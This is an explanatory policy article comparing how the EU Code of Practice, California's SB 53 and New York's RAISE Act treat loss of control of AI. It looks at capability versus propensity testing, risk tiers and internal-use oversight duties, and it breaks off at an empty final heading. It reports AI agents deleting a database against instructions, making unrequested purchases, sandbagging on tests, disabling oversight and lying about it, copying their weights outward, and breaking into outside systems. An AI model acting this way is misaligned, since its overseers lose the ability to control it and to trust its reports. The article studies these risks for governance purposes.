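# How regulatory risk lists steer attention toward or away from loss of control of AI

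## Loss of control and the three rulebooks that list AI risks

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Governments now want developers of the most capable models to look for this and other large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. Three rulebooks set out these duties: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Each contains a risk list, a set of categories of harm that developers have to assess. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, and they cannot test for everything, so the choice of categories could determine what they study, or it could change only the paperwork.

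### What the term covers

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a coding AI that wiped an entire production database (the live one that a service runs on) despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. No attacker was involved, and nobody wanted the deletion.

Misuse is nearly the opposite of loss of control. If someone asks a model to help break into a hospital's network and it complies, the model is under control, but the person controlling it means harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, accordingly puts misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The two categories overlap a little, because a person could also deliberately build a system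 that escapes human control or instruct one to do so, as the report notes.

Whether the deleted database counts as loss of control depends on which definition one uses, and Stix and colleagues found that policymakers have no shared one they could act on. They compared two definitions that had both come out of long consultations. The EU Code's definition depends on whether people can "reliably direct" a model. Read literally, it covers the deleted database and even a model that cheats on a test. The first *International AI Safety Report*, of January 2025, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes both. Other safety-critical industries did not offer a usable definition either. In aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, and in the nuclear industry a missing radioactive source.

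The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues uses a somewhat broader definition. It covers systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so an event can now count even if control could be regained. A deleted database still falls far short of this definition.

Apollo's proposal is to talk about degrees. Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed these on two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of this:

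- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion, which is the inflation-adjusted figure at which a 2011 US government risk assessment began to treat a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The database belongs here. So does a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without asking, when its user had only wanted to know the cheapest option.
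- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal.
- Strict loss of control is total and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all four end in human extinction.

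Only the upper two degrees are loss of control in Apollo's sense. The scheme provides useful vocabulary, but the measurement behind it is weak. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot represent an event that does little economic damage but is very persistent, such as a model copying itself onto outside servers and staying there. They also argue that the EU Code was never meant to cover mere deviations. One reason they give is that the scenarios in the literature are all large, but this may only show that people write scenarios about disasters. Their better reason is that a "systemic risk" under the Code must have a significant impact on the EU market, which the loss of one database would not have.

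A developer trying to comply can read the term narrowly and truthfully report that it has never lost control of a model. If it reads the term literally, it would regularly find cases to study. Stix and colleagues concede that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, which is a reason not to ignore them whatever the law means.

### Capability and propensity

Evaluators separate a model's capability, what it can do when pushed to its best performance, from its propensity, what it tends to do when nobody is forcing the behaviour. In the database case the capability was trivial, since any coding agent with the right access can delete a database, and customers want it to be able to. The problem was that the system deleted the database against instructions, in a setting that gave it the access.

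Bengio and colleagues generalise this into three conditions, all of them necessary for loss of control. The model must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

With misuse, a human supplies the intention, so a tester who wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen mostly needs to measure the model's capability and then check how well its safeguards hold. If the model can't help even when pushed, the tester can rule out that risk for that model. A low capability score can also rule out loss of control. But a high score is little evidence of whether the model would ever use its capabilities, so the tester then has to measure its propensity to use them.

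Testing a model's propensities is much harder than testing its abilities, because the tester has to see how it behaves unprompted, and models increasingly recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning text that OpenAI's o3 model generated during an evaluation, suggesting that the task might be an alignment test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions, so the problem affects capability measurements too. Some results are also hard to interpret. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This is good evidence of ability but weaker evidence of propensity, since the behaviour was partly a response to the instruction.

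In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents could not yet work on their own for long. That judgment needs re-examining because that summer, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

There is also no agreement on which capabilities loss of control would require, what those capabilities consist of, or how much of each would be dangerous. Stix and colleagues consider this reason enough to work for now on the model's surroundings, such as where people deploy it, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. The EU Code focuses more on the model itself. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), developers must examine propensities as a source of risk, but the risk tiers they use to judge a model must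 be measurable and based on capabilities. Misuse fits that format better than loss of control does. A list could therefore name loss of control and still steer testing toward other risks through the kind of evidence it requires.

### The three instruments in December 2026

The EU Code is voluntary but gets its force from the AI Act, which is binding. According to CSET, regulators presume that a developer following the Code complies with the Act, so the developer need not prove compliance another way. Every signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. Meta announced that it would not. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan,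 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks, and it protects whistleblowers. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act borrows much of its language from SB 53, but its reporting deadline is markedly different, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report within 72 hours, and they must warn a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

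| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary code under a binding EU regulation | California statute | New York statute |
| Whom it binds | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ training operations; the AI Act binds non-signatories too | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
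| Date of effect | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
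| Account followed | CSET; Stan | The Paypers; the statute | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% penalty is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to them. According to Punto Informatico, the lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters for loss of control because a model can evade its developer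 before anyone has bought access to it, and on the lawyers' reading the developer would have no obligations to the EU for that period.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings would open that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

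New York is in the preparation stage. Its registration portal for large developers opened on 10 November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Both state laws have been under threat of federal override, or preemption, for the past year. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The closest to a statute is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026. Its original text would have barred states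 from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

That threat has receded. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text is not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without any comprehensive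 federal law.

### What steering would mean

A risk list steers attention if research, tests, staff or money go somewhere they would not have gone without the list. If a developer had always planned to test whether its model resists shutdown, and now files the results under a heading from the EU Code, the Code has not steered its attention. A list can also steer attention away from loss of control. A team with a fixed budget might drop an awkward propensity study because a weapons test yields a number that a regulator will accept. That would be crowding out, meaning that stronger incentives to work on one risk reduce effort on another.

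A risk can appear in law, company documents, or research, but its presence in one is poor evidence of its presence in the others. A legislature can name loss of control without any developer running a new experiment. A developer can quickly add a section on it to its safety framework. Research can also grow because people in the field are worried about the risk, even if no law names it.

Developers had other reasons to worry in the months when the new rules took effect. The EU duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The break-ins followed that summer. The rules, the more capable agents or the break-ins could each explain a new team or a new test. Bengio and colleagues also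 report that most leading developers now evaluate new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control. One would expect this whether the EU Code were working or had never existed.

Comparisons can partly isolate a list's effect. A researcher can compare a company's documents from before and after a list appeared, risks that a list names with similar risks that it omits, or signatories with a company like Meta that refused to sign. Each comparison is imperfect. Meta is still subject to the AI Act, and a developer that expects a law may change its plans a year before the law takes effect, in which case a comparison around that date would show no change.

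## Does each legal text name loss of control?

Of the three risk lists, only the one in the EU Code contains the words "loss of control". The lists in SB 53 and the RAISE Act include a narrower risk, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This counts only if it could hurt dozens of people or destroy property on a huge scale. Both state laws use the phrase "loss of control" when they define a critical safety incident (an event that a developer must report to the state), but neither defines the phrase itself.

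### The EU Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four specified systemic risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The possible sources it lists include abilities, such as self-replication and self-improvement, and tendencies, such as power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. This definition doesn't require a person who means harm, whereas the other three all begin with a model "enabling" something, usually for such a person.

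The first legal consequence of being on this list comes in Measure 2.1, under which a developer identifies risks by two routes. It compiles its own list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, examines them, and keeps the ones it finds to be systemic. It then adds the four specified risks, whatever it thinks of them. Economic security, concentration of power and even non-human welfare are among the examples that developers must draw on for their own list, but a developer can examine any of these and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. A developer that considers loss of control to be science fiction still has to take it through every later step:

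- It writes scenarios in which the risk comes about (Measure 2.2). The number and level of detail only have to be "appropriate".
- It evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.2). This must include open-ended testing, which is meant to turn up behaviour that nobody predicted.
- It models the risk (Measure 3.3), which means tracing the pathways that lead from the model to the harm.
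- It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a single word such as "moderate" is also an acceptable format.
- It decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1) and goes ahead only if it is (Measure 4.2).

The last step is much stronger than anything in the two state laws. It applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and start again from risk identification. CSET notes that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

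The people who evaluate a model for a given risk also need expertise in that risk, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test for the risk, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception could matter a lot for loss of control, because so few people know how to test for it. The Code also doesn't tell a developer how to divide its effort among the four risks. Management must oversee an allocation of people, money and computing power that is "appropriate" for the systemic risks, and a company could decide that weapons and hacking deserve nine tenths of it.

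These commitments bind only the companies that signed the Code. The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, which is weaker than the presumption of compliance that CSET describes. A signatory that runs one token test for loss of control therefore can't assume that it is safe from enforcement by the Commission.

Under one recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation), readers who are unsure of a risk's scope should refer to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. This supports Apollo's view that the Code was not written for small deviations. Small deviations can still matter as evidence. A near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, is one of the reasons a developer must update its report to the AI Office.

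### Measure 4.1 and the pull toward capability tests

Measure 4.1 governs how a developer decides that a risk is low enough to proceed. For each risk, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics.

When tiers don't suit a risk, a developer can write a different kind of acceptance criterion, unless the risk is one of the four specified ones. Naming loss of control therefore makes its assessment compulsory and also requires a format built around capabilities. Suppose a developer decided on its own that its model's habit of flattering users was a systemic risk, and tiers did not suit it. The developer could then set a purely behavioural limit, such as a maximum rate of flattery in test conversations. Such a limit would not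 satisfy the measure for loss of control, even though behaviour matters at least as much as ability for that risk.

This format can miss whether a model tries to escape without being told to. In a hypothetical example, two models each succeed in 60% of attempts when testers instruct them to copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. In ordinary work, the first model never tries to do this, while the second tries about once in every 500 long tasks. A system based on the success rate would put both models in the same tier. The developer could include the rate of unprompted attempts in the tier's definition, but it doesn't have to.

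The 60% figure might take a few dozen runs to establish. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one unprompted attempt from the second model, a tester would need to watch about 1,500 long tasks, assuming the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Few safety teams would choose the second measurement if the first satisfied the rule.

Other parts of the Code also encourage developers to measure capabilities more than propensities. One tier must always lie above the model, so a developer whose model passes the top tier has to define a higher one and design harder capability tests for it. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. A developer can avoid outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which it shows partly through scores on light-weight benchmarks. There must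 also be no *known* difference in propensities that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse, but a developer that never measured propensities can meet this condition because it knows of no difference. Samwald and colleagues partly close this gap by requiring a safety margin for missing information, but they don't specify how wide it should be.

The standard for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full range of what it does, also fits misuse better than loss of control. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the "misuse actors" in the scenario, but a loss-of-control scenario may not have any such actors. Evaluators must also match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, including its tools, and this second requirement is the useful one for loss of control.

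There is still a good case for the capability rule. Good behaviour during a test is weak evidence when models can recognise tests, so a rule that let developers declare a model safe because it behaved well would be easy to abuse. Ruling out the alternative criteria also stops a company from claiming that loss of control can't be measured and writing a vague criterion instead. The drafters' options were also limited, because the AI Act itself defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities".

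This defence works best for models that can't yet do much, since a low capability score is enough to justify proceeding with them. Once a model can copy itself or plan over long periods, the developer knows from its reaching the tier that it needs safeguards, but not whether it will try to get around them. The decision to proceed then depends on whether it will.

Developers can't ignore propensities entirely. When they identify risks, they have to consider the ten propensities that Appendix 1.3.2 lists as potential sources of systemic risk. These include misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", harmful resistance to goal modification, "colluding" with other AI systems and lawlessness (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position). Measure 3.2 then calls for evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or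 effects", where affordances are things like access to tools. Evaluators have to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately scoring low (sandbagging). When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must take account of everything found in the earlier steps, including any worrying result about behaviour, even if no tier mentions behaviour. Their report to the AI Office must also describe the model's propensities.

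The weak point is the "and/or" in Measure 3.2. A developer could read it as permission to test only capabilities, although that reading would fit poorly with a definition of loss of control that mentions power-seeking. Overall, the Code always requires developers to measure capabilities, but it only requires them to think about propensities and leaves them a lot of freedom over how thoroughly to investigate them.

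Outside its risk list, the Code also addresses loss of control directly in its security rules, which count AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Developers must protect against models that copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage training, for example by running them inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments). These rules apply regardless of how the developer has defined its tiers, but they exempt any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

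### What the state laws count

Both state laws base their duties on one defined term, "catastrophic risk". The definition is almost identical in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the enacted law, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its present form. Both versions list three things a model might do: give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

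Each of these counts as a catastrophic risk only if there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must arise from a single incident. In New York's text, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

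The dollar figure happens to be close to the upper limit of what Apollo calls deviation, so in practice the state definition leaves out roughly what Apollo would. The EU Code has a similar effect but uses a vaguer phrase about market impact, with the advantage that a developer can't exclude a risk by estimating its damage at $900 million, just below a fixed threshold.

The rest of the definition is fairly broad. It covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes a model that escapes during training, even if nobody has bought access to it. The model only has to contribute materially to the harm. The clause on autonomous cyberattacks and crimes also covers part of what people normally mean by loss of control. If an agent autonomously broke into a hospital network and patients died, a developer could file the risk under that clause without deciding whether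 the agent had "evaded" anyone. A developer could therefore do serious work on agents that act against their instructions while writing very little under the heading of control.

"Developer or user" is harder to interpret. The "or" suggests that evading either one is enough, so an agent that obeys its developer's settings while defying the user would qualify. Neither law specifies whether a model would also qualify when a user persuades it to ignore its safety training. The developer has in some sense lost control, but the user hasn't, and it seems odd to describe the model as evading anyone.

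SB 53 names loss of control in its findings, the opening statements in which a legislature gives its reasons. The findings list it with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as an example of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". The matching finding in the New York bill mentions "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" but gives no examples. Findings create no duties, but courts can use them to interpret a law's terms, so a developer would find it harder to argue in California than in New York that the legislature had only misuse in mind.

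Both laws require a large developer's safety framework to cover the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Measure 4.1 has the same emphasis on capability, but the EU Code balances it with a long list of propensities, which the state laws lack. However, the state laws prescribe no format, so a developer could add a threshold for how often its models disobey instructions.

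### A discrepancy over the New York wording

The Wiley alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* makes New York's control clause look narrower than it is. According to the alert, the clause applies only if a model evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Under that reading, a developer could dismiss much evasive behaviour as not risky enough to count.

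S 8828, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* identifies as the amending bill, has no such condition. Its clause ends after the words "developer or user". The phrase about increased risk appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, where it limits the reporting of models that deceive their developers. The Assembly's companion bill, A 9449, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same wording in the same places.

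Wiley most likely attached the qualifier to the wrong clause, so the New York and California lists are the same on this point. The Senate bill was printed in January 2026, and its text could have changed before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), published after the signing, also gives the clause without the qualifier. Including the qualifier would make the definition circular, because it would define catastrophic risk partly as an increase in catastrophic risk.

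An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that it has "similar requirements" plus independent audits, but not whether it uses the same risk list.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server outside its developer's network and runs there for three weeks, doing nothing of consequence. Engineers then find and delete the copy.

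This case fits the EU Code's definition well. Nobody could shut the copy down for three weeks, and self-replication is one of the sources listed in the definition. The developer would have good reason to revise its assessment, because it has learned something new about what its model can do and tends to do.

The event caused no deaths or damage, so it was not a catastrophe under the state laws. But the laws define a risk, and an idle copy is decent evidence that a later copy might not be idle. A careful developer would treat the episode as a sign of catastrophic risk and adjust its framework, but a less careful one could answer that it foresees no path from an idle copy to 50 deaths. A regulator would have little basis in the statutory text to dispute that answer.

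Suppose several hundred companies hand purchasing, hiring and code review to AI agents, and each saves money by cutting the staff who check the agents' decisions. Five years later, nobody at these companies understands the systems well enough to overrule them, and switching them off would stop the business. Bad decisions have cost $5 billion in total, but none has cost more than $30 million.

The state definition does not cover cases where people give control away, for two reasons. No single incident comes near the threshold, and no model evades anyone's control, because people handed it over. A developer could foresee all of this and still have nothing to assess under the control clause.

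The EU Code does only slightly better. It doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and the companies have arguably lost the ability to direct or shut down the models they depend on. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also fits the case, since it includes effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". However, nearly all the sources of loss of control that the Code mentions are traits of a particular model, such as deception or power-seeking. The developer could also reply that it can switch off its own model at any time and can see only its own customers. It might instead add the problem to the list of risks it compiles itself, as a risk to economic security or to society as a whole. But the problem isn't guaranteed a place on that list, and the developer could decide that it isn't systemic.

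California's review is unlikely to fix this. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has duties. Its mandate does not cover any other definitions, including that of "catastrophic risk". New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

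### The duty on internal use

A less prominent clause in the state laws goes further on loss of control. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from the internal use of its own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Internal use means use by the company's staff, for instance to write code or help train the model's successor, whether or not the public ever has access to the model.

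This duty is the closest that either law comes to addressing what a model tends to do. To write the passage honestly, a developer needs to know what oversight it has over the models it runs internally and whether they ever get around it. A capability test score would not show either. The harm threshold still applies, because the duty concerns catastrophic risk as the laws define it, but the text directs attention to a specific failure that researchers can study.

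The EU Code has no separate heading for internal use, but its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Developers must run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. Their report to the AI Office must also describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but it is due only when the model reaches the market. The state laws are more explicit about models that stay inside the company.

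Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to it. Current New York guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. Because the requirement is for a summary of "any" assessment, a company that made none in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise. But its published framework has to describe how it assesses internal use, so it could not skip assessments for long without departing from that framework.

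Both laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests. The exemption is reasonable, since a detailed account of how models get around oversight would help attackers and competitors. But it also keeps outside researchers from reading the filings most likely to show whether the laws have changed work on loss of control.

### The objection that disclosure sets no standard

Even so, the wording of the state lists may matter little, because neither law sets a standard of adequacy. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and other matters. New York's requirement to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them is firmer, but it is still only a requirement to describe. A company could write that it considers evasion of control unlikely and checks for it with one benchmark, and it would be hard to identify a provision it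 had broken.

The RAISE Act's 2025 text, published by the New York State Senate and repealed by the 2026 amendment, required more than the amended law does. Developers needed protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and they had to describe in detail how their tests assessed whether a model could evade control. In the findings of both laws, the legislatures acknowledged that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

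A published framework has legal force because both laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it has written, and New York's penalty clause expressly covers failure to do so. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. According to The Paypers, a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and work with the office to review the frameworks.

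This reply gives good reason to expect developers to be honest, but much less reason to expect them to make ambitious commitments. If the penalty is for breaking a promise, the easiest way to avoid it is to promise little. The National Law Review advises developers to make their public commitments match their actual testing, which is sound advice, but a company can do that by testing more or by committing to less. Committing to less is probably easier for loss of control than for the other risks. There are no settled tests for it that a reviewer could cite as the normal minimum, so a thin passage about it is harder to criticise than a thin passage about biological weapons.

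The EU Code does contain a standard. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, and a developer must report to the AI Office why each risk is acceptable. It may redact that report only where national security law requires. The developer still writes the first version of the standard, since it chooses its own tiers. "State of the art" is also hard to apply in a young field where researchers disagree about what makes a good test for loss of control. But a regulator can tell a signatory that its tiers are too lax, whereas under the state laws as written, a regulator would have to show that the developer had misled the public, failed to report or publish something, or departed from its own framework.

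The texts compare as follows:

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the risk list | "Loss of control" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Same words as SB 53 |
| "Loss of control" elsewhere in the law | Not needed | In the findings and the definition of a critical safety incident | In the definition of a critical safety incident |
| Scale of harm | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
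| Basis for tiers | Capabilities, with propensities optional | Capabilities, at levels the developer chooses | Same as SB 53 |
| Attention to behaviour | Ten propensities as possible sources of risk | Models circumventing oversight, under internal use | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Assess the risk, and proceed only if it is acceptable | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a detailed framework and comply with it |
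| A model copies itself and does no harm | Fits the definition | Fits if the developer foresees a catastrophe from such copying | Same as SB 53 |
| Oversight fades across many companies | Arguable | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Text followed | Samwald and colleagues | AGORA | New York State Senate |

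## How loss of control entered the lists

The three lists reuse phrases that governments and AI companies had agreed on in 2023, before any of the three instruments existed. EU negotiators copied a phrase about control from a summit declaration into the AI Act, and the Code later based a compulsory category on it. California added evasion of control to its list only after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill. New York then replaced its own list with California's.

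If a developer and a legislature both took a category from the same source, the similarity between their texts is not evidence that the law changed the developer's plans.

### Control in recital 110

The EU Code's drafters had a legal reason to include loss of control. Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risk, including risks that "international approaches" had already identified. The first of these are intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital then lists weapons, hacking, interference with physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy.

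The AI Act's phrase about control appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and more than two dozen countries endorsed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, about five weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act. Much of the rest of the Act's list follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued two days before the summit. The G7 code resembles voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments already included the capacity of models to copy themselves.

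The British government had planned the summit around misuse and loss of control, and gave loss of control its own round table. Participants discussed elections, inequality and other effects on society at a separate one.

The word "unintended" in the recital separates this risk from misuse. The phrase "human intent" makes the test whether a model does what people meant it to do, which is a question about behaviour more than ability. Someone writing a code from the recital alone could easily have centred it on propensities. The emphasis had shifted a little by November 2024, when IEU Monitoring (2024) carried a question-and-answer text that referred to "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models", mentioning autonomy instead of human intent.

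The recital mentions discrimination and privacy in the same sentence as control, and doesn't rank its examples. It therefore explains why loss of control was eligible for a compulsory list, but not why it stayed on the list when discrimination came off.

### From six compulsory risks to four

The AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting, and one criterion was that they had no financial interest in the outcome. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops with the companies the Code would cover.

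The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft listed six risks for developers to base their assessment on. Loss of control got a single line, which Akin's *EU AI Act in Action* gives as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous GPAI [general-purpose AI] models". The automated use of models for AI research was a separate item, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code* also shows, and so was large-scale discrimination.

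The European Commission's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gave participants 500 characters to say which risks the drafters should add to the main list. The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, so outsiders can't trace a change to a particular company or campaign group unless that organization published its submission.

The second draft renamed the category "loss of human oversight", and the third restored the original label because stakeholders had found it clearer. The category stayed on the list throughout, so by then the dispute seems to have been about its name.

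The third draft cut the compulsory list to four risks. It moved discrimination to an optional list, alongside privacy, the environment, democratic processes and abusive sexual imagery. It also made automated AI research part of loss of control, broadening that category.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
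| Place of discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | Developers must consider it, but can find that it isn't systemic |
| Meaning of loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Inability to oversee and control autonomous models, where large-scale threats may result | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Automated AI research | A separate risk | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |

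The final wording is broader than the third draft's. It applies to any model the Code covers, whether or not it is "autonomous", and it no longer mentions a large-scale threat as the result, although the AI Act's general definition of systemic risk still includes a test of scale. The drafters also added power-seeking behaviour to the possible sources of the risk.

In another respect, the final wording is narrower than the third draft, which covered an inability to "oversee" models as well as to control them. Suppose a company's engineers can switch off a coding model whenever they like, but it writes so much code that they no longer know what it is doing. The third draft would have covered this loss of oversight fairly clearly. Under the final text, one has to argue that people who can't follow a model's work can't "reliably direct" it. The drafters also removed a sentence on intentional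 modifications and attempts to bypass safeguards as ways control could be lost. The final definition doesn't mention cases where a person deliberately releases a model from control, though it doesn't exclude them.

### How the risk tiers changed

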